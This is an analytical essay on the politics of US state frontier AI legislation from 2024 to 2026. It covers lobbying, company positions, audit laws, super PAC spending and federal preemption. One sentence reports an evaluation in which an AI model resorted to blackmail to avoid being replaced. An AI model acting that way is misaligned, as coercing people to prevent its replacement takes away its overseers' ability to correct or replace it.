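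Anthropic's change of position is more informative than the count. The company gave SB 1047 only lukewarm backing but supported SB 53 outright. In its letter, it preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did. Anthropic took catastrophic risk seriously in both years, so SB 53's lighter requirements best explain its warmer support.

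Anthropic had also worked to shape SB 53. San Francisco Public Press (2026), in an investigation openly critical of the industry's influence, reports that the company spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, though some of that money may have gone toward other bills.

### Fewer opponents than in 2024

The number of opponents changed much more from 2024 to 2025 than it did within 2025. SB 1047 had more than 150 opponents. In September 2025, SB 53 had nine opponents and 56 listed supporters, although Encode appears among the supporters under three names.

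Most of the SB 1047 opponents missing from SB 53's list of supporters and opponents were probably the startups that had signed Andreessen Horowitz's and Y Combinator's letters. Neither investor is on the list, and the only AI developer on it is Anthropic, as a supporter. The startups' absence matters because compliance costs explained their opposition to SB 1047 less well than they explained other opponents'.

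Companies had less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047. It did not forbid the release of any model, its fines were far smaller than SB 1047's could have been, and its full duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A startup that had feared losing access to Meta's open models under SB 1047 no longer had much reason to sign a letter against SB 53.

Opponents of SB 53 had plenty of material for claiming that doomers were behind it. Its registered supporters included the Existential Risk Observatory, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project, which is run by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The startups may still have stayed away because nobody told them this, but if the label had reliably recruited startups in 2024, it is odd that investors didn't use it to build another coalition in 2025.

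Companies may have kept lobbying even though few were listed as opponents, because a company can press for amendments in private without opposing a bill publicly. San Francisco Public Press describes heavy pressure on legislators in the weeks before the bill passed. It asked Wiener for records of his contacts with the industry and got no answer, and officials in the legislature refused to release them. Public hostility clearly fell between 2024 and 2025, but private pressure may have fallen much less.

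### The RAISE Act's heavier duties

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more demanding than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whether or not they had any revenue. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, this would have included companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to train large models without selling anything. Developers' safety plans had to describe measures that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and developers could not release a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

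The act also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a cheaper one with similar abilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million. The law firm also explains that developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

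Of the 79 letters to legislators that San Francisco Public Press counted, 73 supported the bill. The opposition was narrow but well funded. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Governor Hochul for a veto. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, according to state records that Transformer examined. One contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included online petitions and recruiting local people to speak up.

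The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google for advertisements about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times. These sums are small for New York lobbying but unusually well documented. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, but the state's records don't show which side they took.

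The network's public campaign focused on economic arguments, although it was aimed at voters rather than legislators and so was a natural place for doomer framing. Its advertisements on X warned that overregulation could "wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". The American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, focuses on startups, paperwork, investment and a patchwork of state laws. It comes closest to the doomer charge when it warns against "premature regulation based on hypothetical harms", but it does not mention extinction, effective altruism or a pause.

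The page exaggerated some of its claims about cost. It says that "every startup will eventually be covered" because spending counts toward the $100 million limit over the life of a company and includes all the research behind its models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the total does accumulate, but it consists of computing costs for training frontier models. A startup that never trains one would get no closer to the limit. As with Andreessen Horowitz's letter about SB 1047, the exaggeration was about who would have to comply.

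State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried the RAISE Act in the Senate, told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his bill to protect children online two years earlier. He had reason to portray his opponents as formidable. But if he is right, technology companies lobbied about as hard against a child safety bill, whose supporters nobody considered doomers, as they did against the RAISE Act.

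### Hochul's rewrite

In December 2025 Hochul sent the legislature a "redline", a copy of the bill marked up with the changes she wanted before she would sign it. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites two people who had read the redline and said it replaced the entire text with California's, almost word for word. After negotiations, Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

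| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
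| Incidents that developers must report | Include events that only raise the risk of harm | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine and San Francisco Public Press both report final fines of $3 million for repeat violations, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes a limit of $1 million per violation.

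The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now covers fewer incidents. The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model within that time, while the amended law requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. The main exception is an incident that poses a "catastrophic risk", which a developer must report before it causes harm. San Francisco Public Press points out that the developer would first have to predict how much damage the incident might do.

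New York's amended law still differs from California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several important provisions of the original bill survived. The law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the burden on developers could grow again without a new vote.

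Opponents had asked for this kind of change. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and startups had been urging legislators to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, cites a representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry group, who had said the same to the New York Times. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's during negotiations, and that Hochul's redline went further than the group had asked.

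These requests are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies were mainly reacting to doomers. SB 53 had the backing of the Future of Life Institute and at least two groups with "existential risk" in their names, and it required developers to publish plans for dealing with models that escape human control. A company that rejected laws because of who supported them would not have asked New York to adopt that one. SB 53 differed from the RAISE Act because it required less and the largest developers already had to obey it in California. Copying it in New York would have required almost nothing new of them.

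This explains the groups that wanted changes better than those that wanted a veto. The American Innovators Network told New Yorkers to ask Hochul for a veto, not for California's text. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other author, told Transformer that he had shown early drafts to the AI companies it would affect and that some had responded in detail. He said venture capital groups in California had offered no edits and later spent heavily to kill the bill. The investors' public arguments were about jobs and startups, so their refusal to bargain is not evidence that they were afraid of doomers. They may have wanted no state law at all.

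New York's records don't include lobbyists' positions, so they also can't show whether opponents dropped their objections once they had the lighter text. It is also unclear whether the companies' arguments moved Hochul. One person who had read the redline guessed that she was afraid of the super PAC that was attacking Bores. Both sides had also raised money for her. Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign, and Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held fundraisers. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions.

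### Milder language and the governor's experts

SB 53 imposed weaker duties than SB 1047, and its supporters also talked about it differently. In its 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety quoted its own statement on extinction. In September 2025, a coalition led by Encode (2025) and the youth group Design It For Us asked Newsom to sign SB 53 in a letter that began with the harm social media had done to children. Signatories included Mothers Against Media Addiction and Common Sense Media. The letter described the bill as "basic transparency measures" and did not mention extinction.

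SB 53 had both gentler language and lighter duties than SB 1047, so comparing the two bills can't show how much each change contributed to the smaller opposition to SB 53. If companies opposed SB 1047 because of talk about extinction, the gentler language could explain the difference, and the lighter duties may have mattered less.

The order of events in 2025 helps separate the effect of the sponsors' language from the effect of the bill's duties. The sponsors' letter in April was already mild, focusing on employees who need to report dangers without losing their jobs, and the bill had no registered opponents. In July the sponsors were still writing about transparency and "trust but verify", but six groups opposed the bill. Its duties had grown considerably, while the sponsors' tone had hardly changed. Changes in language therefore can't explain why opposition appeared, though they may explain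 why it never reached the scale of 2024.

Extinction also remained part of the debate. In their July analysis, the Assembly committee's staff quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and described a test in which an AI model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. CalChamber's coalition still wrote mainly about definitions and disclosure.

The other rival explanation is about who backed the ideas. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics. The group published its final report in June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener added the safety duties to SB 53 and said they drew on the group's recommendations. Because Li had helped lead that work, it would have been hard to dismiss the result as a doomer project.

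The report does seem to have changed how people argued. Supporters showed which recommendation each part of the bill carried out. CalChamber's coalition quoted the report against the bill, citing its warning that rules should not depend on the size of the developer. Anthropic cited the working group as a reason for supporting the bill. Once both sides accepted the report as the standard, there was less room to argue about anyone's beliefs.

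But the working group's authority did not prevent opposition. SB 53 had no registered opponents before the report came out, and it had six soon after Wiener rewrote it to follow the report. The September amendments moved the bill further from the report in some respects. Legislators removed the outside audits, which committee staff had defended as an application of the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and raised the revenue threshold, although the group had cautioned against thresholds of that kind. Anthropic sent its letter of support when the bill was less demanding, although an earlier version had been closer to the report.

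New York had no equivalent panel, so a California report should have carried less weight there. Companies still asked for California's text, perhaps because its duties were lighter or because they wanted the same rules in both states.

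## Rival companies and what each stood to gain

A safety rule may cost one company millions, cost another nothing, and be profitable for a third. If companies took positions according to their interests, it should be possible to predict which ones would oppose a frontier bill without knowing what anyone thought of its sponsors.

### Positions that interest would predict

For example, the main duties in Illinois's 2026 frontier AI bill, SB 315, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year.

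A large developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic already tests its models and publishes safety documents, so it has done most of this work. The audit is new, but its cost probably grows more slowly than revenue. If an audit costs $2 million, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.004 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The largest developers should therefore tolerate the rule, and might welcome it if they have rivals near the threshold. But potential damages grow with the number of people who use a model, so the same companies should fight a bill that makes them liable for what their customers do.

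Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or modify the model. They then can't monitor it or switch it off, but they can publish a safety framework as easily as any other developer. They should therefore mind SB 315 much less than a bill like SB 1047, which exposed them to lawsuits over later misuse.

Most start-ups earn far less than SB 315's $500 million threshold. The bill costs them nothing and burdens their largest competitors, so they should be indifferent or mildly pleased. They would have reason to object if a rule made open models scarcer, or if they expected to cross the threshold soon. Their investors have more to lose, because a venture capital firm makes most of its money from the few companies that become enormous, and the rule will eventually apply to those companies.

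Businesses that only use AI have no duties under a frontier bill. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that SB 315 will change their contracts with AI suppliers, but that is a much smaller burden than the duties they would have under an automated-decision bill.

| Type of firm | Position that interest predicts | Position taken |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers with safety teams | Accept transparency and audits, oppose liability | Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047; OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 |
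| Open-weight developers | Oppose responsibility for released models | Meta opposed SB 1047 |
| Start-ups | Indifferent, unless they would lose access to open models | More than a hundred signed letters against SB 1047; a start-up coalition objected to SB 315's audits |
| Investors | Oppose | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed SB 1047 |
| Businesses that only use AI | Ignore frontier bills, oppose automated-decision bills | Hospitals, drug makers and employers opposed automated-decision bills; CalChamber opposed both kinds |

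Most of these positions match what each company stood to gain. Businesses that use AI fit the pattern too. In 2026, CalChamber led the opposition to SB 947, a union-sponsored bill that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. CalChamber warned of "compliance problems for employers", according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), but Newsom signed the bill.

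CalChamber's opposition to SB 53 is harder to explain this way, because few of its members would ever have to comply with the bill. The most likely explanation is that CalChamber let the members with the most at stake decide its position, but its letters don't show which members asked for what.

The positions start-ups took are the hardest to explain by what they stood to gain. Start-ups either misjudged how the bills would affect them, followed their investors, or were put off by something else, possibly doomer framing. Their conduct in Illinois therefore deserves a close look.

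### Illinois adds audits

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 became public on 13 May 2026. Eight days later, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The House passed it 110 to 0 within a week of the Senate vote (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

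Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act but adds an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Supporters of SB 315 openly connected it with catastrophe. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) described them as wanting safeguards before AI "outruns government oversight – or humanity". Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, said it protected the public from "the most catastrophic risks". The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, testified that three leading developers' own evaluations had found that their models could meaningfully help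 someone build a biological weapon. SB 315 was thus as closely linked to fears of catastrophe as SB 53 had been, and it required more than SB 53 did.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard that focused on the "most capable" models and the worst harms. CBS News says both companies supported the bill throughout, so neither seems to have made its support conditional on changes, as Anthropic had with SB 1047. But Anthropic did ask for changes. The late amendments came from requests and recommendations by Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. They specified who could act as an auditor and what an audit had to cover, protected proprietary information, delayed the audits until 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. The news reports don't separate Anthropic's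 requests from the others, so it's unclear whether Anthropic asked for the delay or the bar on lawsuits.

The objections to the audits came from TechNet and the American Innovators Network, the lobby group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. TechNet's representative said that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the network, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers.

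But the law requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a start-up without a lawyer is very unlikely to have that much. Kudon replied that small companies that adapt large models could fall under the definition of a frontier developer, and that as AI grows, $500 million "is actually not that much money". The small companies he describes still wouldn't face audits, because their revenue would be below the threshold. His point about growth is fair, though it is a worry for companies that expect to become very large and for their shareholders.

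Kudon also complained that the audits broke a principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework". A year earlier, his network had been asking New Yorkers to demand a veto of the RAISE Act, and he was now defending the framework that came out of it. He may simply have been making the best of a defeat. Still, a group that objected to these laws because doomers had promoted them would have found it hard to accept two of them as the baseline. In the testimony that Shaw Local quotes, Kudon talks about money, lawyers and consistency between states.

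The two companies that would have to pay for the audits supported them, while a coalition whose members were mostly exempt objected. The start-ups' position fits their investors' interests well but their own badly.

### California registers the auditors

California took a gentler approach to audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan. Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register, avoid conflicts of interest and keep the reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials, called independent verification organisations.

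These laws also offer developers a benefit. An audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq. An earlier version of SB 813 may have gone further. Certification could have protected developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary. If companies acted only out of self-interest, a large developer should like a voluntary audit that lowers its legal risk at least as much as it likes the compulsory one in Illinois.

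The AI policy nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 10 to 0 in April 2025 and the Appropriations Committee 5 to 2 the following January. By mid-2026, California Assembly staff were writing that mandatory outside evaluation of advanced AI was gaining support from companies and from officials in Washington and other states. That remark is about the industry in general, so it is weaker evidence that the leading laboratories wanted SB 813 than their testimony is that they wanted SB 315.

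AB 1405 began with three supporters, all privacy or technology accountability groups, and no registered opponents, according to an early California Assembly analysis. A coalition that included CalChamber and the trade group TechCA later called the bill premature and said it imposed "a mandatory third-party AI auditing regime", in the words of a California Legislature analysis. The law Newsom signed does not impose such a regime, and according to the early analysis, the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out".

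The letter from BSA, which represents business software companies such as Adobe and Autodesk, helps explain the alarm. BSA said that AI auditing was still immature and that a single national law would work best. It also objected to AB 1405 "combined with AB 1018", the automated-decision bill that would have made outside audits compulsory for a great many businesses. A register of auditors would have cost those businesses nothing by itself, but it would have removed one of their better arguments against AB 1018, that there were no qualified auditors to hire. On this reading, they opposed AB 1405 to protect themselves against AB 1018. Opponents of SB 1047 could have reasoned the same way about its sponsors' more radical proposals, but AB 1018 was about discrimination.

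### Advantage, conviction or a national standard

A leading laboratory might support rules on itself because it expects them to hurt its competitors, believes the risks are real, or wants to decide what the eventual national standard looks like.

SB 315 would do little to keep small companies out of the market, which is the competitive motive usually attributed to large companies that support regulation. Its $500 million threshold puts the burden on the bill's supporters and exempts their challengers. The supporters could still gain smaller advantages. A developer with an established safety team gains on rivals of similar size that don't have one. The bill also bars private lawsuits under the law and reserves AI regulation to the state, so developers won't face a separate set of rules in Chicago. A company with no interest in safety might accept the audits to get these benefits.

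Conviction explains Anthropic's positions better than it explains OpenAI's. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and SB 315 in 2026, and it gave $40 million to a group that defends state AI laws. Its convictions did not lead it to support every safety bill, since it was cautious about SB 1047. But the evidence about risk had also changed by 2026. Laboratories were reporting dangerous capabilities in their own models, and Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. A company could sincerely have thought regulation premature in 2024 and overdue two years later. However, Anthropic also sells itself as the careful laboratory, so the policies it believes in are much the same as those that help its business, and its support for these bills can't show whether conviction or commercial interest came first.

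OpenAI's conduct best fits a wish for a national standard. OpenAI thinks AI should be regulated only at the federal level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), yet it testified for a state law. The two positions are compatible if nearly identical laws in three large states amount to a national rule while Congress does nothing. Shaw Local says Illinois lawmakers were seeking such a "de facto" standard, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to. A wish for uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI supported Illinois's law even though the audits made it different from the other two. It may have considered audits a minor burden, or expected other states to copy them.

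Whichever motive mattered most, the prominence of groups worried about catastrophe did not deter either company. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a bill backed by such groups that would have exposed it to lawsuits and large penalties. In 2026 it supported another bill with such backers that carried neither risk.

### Two networks of super PACs

The companies' supporters also fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

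Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants one national framework for AI in place of state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation based partly on Federal Election Commission filings, puts the network's funding at $125 million, with $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found it.

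Two former members of Congress set up Public First Action as a counterweight. The group supports state AI laws and opposes federal efforts to freeze them "without adequate federal safeguards", according to its website, as quoted in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Most of its known funding is $40 million from Anthropic. Although the group campaigns for transparency, it is a type of nonprofit that need not name its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million. The restriction may mean little in practice, because money for policy work frees other donations for election spending.

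| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($100 million); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Committee for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
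| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the election. The win rates are weak evidence of persuasion, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats.

Other totals differ because they count different things. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, while Koltai found about $52 million in disbursements by early November, of which $40 million was transfers to its own two committees. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the Intercept's analysis of the filings, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure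 rules. On the other side, Koltai traced $24.3 million from Public First Action to its three super PACs. The group claims $63 million, and the filings don't show what made up the rest.

Pro-regulation money therefore matched or exceeded industry money in these elections, which had not happened in most of the state lobbying fights. Both networks' money came largely from people who have grown rich from AI.

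### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, the state assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as a target in November 2025, while the bill still needed Governor Hochul's signature, and soon promised to spend at least $10 million. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores wrote that the group wanted to "make an example" of him so that other politicians would leave AI alone.

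The wording of the advertisements shows what the group's strategists thought would persuade Democratic voters. *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026, for CNN) describes one that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. "Manhattan is smarter than that." Bores replied that he had quit Palantir over the ICE contract. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

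This advertisement presented Bores as too close to a technology company, which is almost the opposite of doomer framing. A doomer attack would have presented him as an enemy of technology. The same network did use the label with a different audience. When CNN asked about state regulation, the network's strategist Jesse Hunt said the question was "How doomer do we get here" and warned against policymakers who "fall prey to fringe ideology". None of the industry's formal letters against SB 1047 is known to use the label, but Hunt, a paid representative of the industry, used it on the record. So the network's people thought the label was suitable for a national reporter, and through him for officials and donors, but they chose a different attack for voters, at least in this advertisement.

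Attacking Bores for writing the RAISE Act could have won him votes, since 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported it in a June 2025 poll, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) points out that campaigns poll and test a message before they spend heavily on it. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group making a case about Democratic advertising, but a super PAC with $125 million could have afforded the same tests.

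The choice of message may be weaker evidence about the doomer label than it seems, because neither network talked much about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention it. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's committees similarly advertised for both a Republican and a Democrat, sounding friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience, and mentioned AI in neither case. If strategists on both sides thought AI was generally a poor subject for persuading voters, that would explain why the campaign against Bores did not mention doomers.

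Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, he had 35 per cent to 39.1 per cent for Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember, according to figures collected by the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Leading the Future probably did not decide the result. Its network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, according to the newsletter, while Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him, or $15 million according to NDTV Profit. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring incumbent, and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous as an opponent of the AI industry. The margin was about four points, so the attacks could have either cost him the race or helped him.

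The defeat is harder to see as a victory over AI regulation because Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The campaign made little sense as a way to elect someone friendlier to the industry, but more sense as a warning to other legislators. Such a warning could change what happens to a bill without any framing, since a politician can fear $10 million in advertisements about ICE without believing anything about doomers.

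But the warning seems to have failed. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the primary that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

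Two politicians who helped write state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help. Rutinel had worked on Colorado's 2024 law. Wiener had sponsored SB 1047, which critics called a doomer project two years earlier, and he ran in San Francisco, where many of the investors and founders who fought the bill work. Jon Ossoff, Georgia's Democratic senator, also won easily, and in his victory speech he attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while they warn that their own products could wipe out humanity.

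Leading the Future stopped being strict about whom it supported. It spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin, and more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly backed state AI regulation. A network that mainly wanted to keep people with "fringe ideology" out of office would probably not have spent money on a supporter of a kill switch. These payments look more like an attempt to buy access to people who were going to win anyway.

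Access may be enough for a group that wants to block legislation. After the election, Hunt noted that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A federal law that overrides state rules would ordinarily need 60 votes too.

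## Opposition to state regulation as such

The usual argument for a federal law overriding state AI laws is that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this argument in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). He complained of "50 different states running in 50 different directions" and said this would be hard on small companies.

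### Why fifty sets of rules cost more than one

A company that sells an AI tool nationally has to read each state's law, work out whether it applies, change its product or paperwork, and check again when the law changes. Some of this cost grows with the number of laws, even if every law is reasonable. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, says in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that differences between state laws slow companies down because developers build features for particular states instead of improving the product, each state becomes a smaller market, and one state's liability rules can make insurers nervous everywhere.

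The argument against separate state laws doesn't depend on who wrote a law or what they believe about extinction. Sacks applied it to California's SB 53, which had many backers who worried about catastrophe. According to MeriTalk, he said the law wasn't bad by itself and that the problem was each state having its own.

The weak point of the patchwork objection is that laws can differ without conflicting. Obsolete, the newsletter that published *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, asked Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supports preemption, for state AI rules that no company could obey at the same time. He pointed to 57 different definitions of AI but had no example of a real contradiction. Colorado's 2024 law seemed to conflict with California's privacy law, because it required companies to keep hiring data that California lets people delete,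 but California's law makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. If laws merely differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one everywhere, so the patchwork costs it what complying with that law costs, plus lawyers' time. If a state copies another state's law, the extra cost should be small, so someone who objects only to the patchwork should mind a copy much less than an original.

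Trade groups also make this complaint about laws unrelated to frontier models. CCIA's 2026 survey of state legislation, which Jones summarizes, covers chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas of people as well as Illinois's audits. Crenshaw bases the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case on Colorado's automated-decision law, citing a projection that the state would lose 40,000 jobs because of it.

### One national rule or none

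"We need a single national standard" can mean that a company wants to obey one law instead of fifty, or that it wants to obey none. Congress has usually replaced the state rules it overrides, as it did for trucking in 1994 and food labels in 1990. In 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on its plan for AI. Obsolete went through what the industry asked for:

| Organisation | Request |
|---|---|
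| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda |
| Google | Preemption and a "unified national framework" for frontier models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Preemption of state restrictions on developing models |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards exist |
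| Amazon | No explicit request for preemption, but a complaint about the patchwork |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | No mention of preemption |

Google and TechNet expected national rules to follow, though neither request commits them to any particular duty. OpenAI wanted voluntary rules. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it developed a national framework. If Congress failed to agree on one, companies would have no AI-specific rules in those areas while the override lasted.

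Senator Wiener told Obsolete that companies had warned of a patchwork of state laws before California passed its 2018 privacy law, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. He accused some of the companies that ask for federal rules of "making it impossible for Congress" to pass them.

A group that wants one national rule should accept, on some terms, a federal bill that overrides state laws and puts real duties on the group's own members. Support for such a bill is a fair test of whether a group wants one rule. Among the people who commented on the 2025 moratorium, Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes closest to passing this test. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but opposed a freeze that left "no national policy as a backstop".

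CCIA's position is still unclear. When the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, CCIA's president welcomed it but warned that "an overly restrictive approach" might lead to lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among nine organisations quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that combines preemption with duties on large developers. The office of one of the bill's authors chose those quotations, so CCIA's absence doesn't show that it opposes the bill.

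A group can fail the test without having been influenced by doomer framing, since most businesses would rather have fewer rules. One lobbyist told Obsolete that the big technology companies all wanted the 2025 moratorium but thought asking for it openly would look greedy.

### What the federal efforts would override

If people in Washington wanted preemption mainly to stop bills written by doomers, we would expect them to target state laws on frontier AI and leave most other state AI laws in place.

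| Federal effort | Frontier laws | Automated-decision laws | Other AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Covered | Covered | Mostly covered |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Covered if "onerous" | Covered if "onerous"; Colorado's is the only state law it names | Covered, with an exception for child safety |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Covered if out of step with the administration's approach | Same | Same, alongside a request for federal child protection rules |
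| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports barred | Rules for businesses that use AI spared | Rules protecting minors spared |

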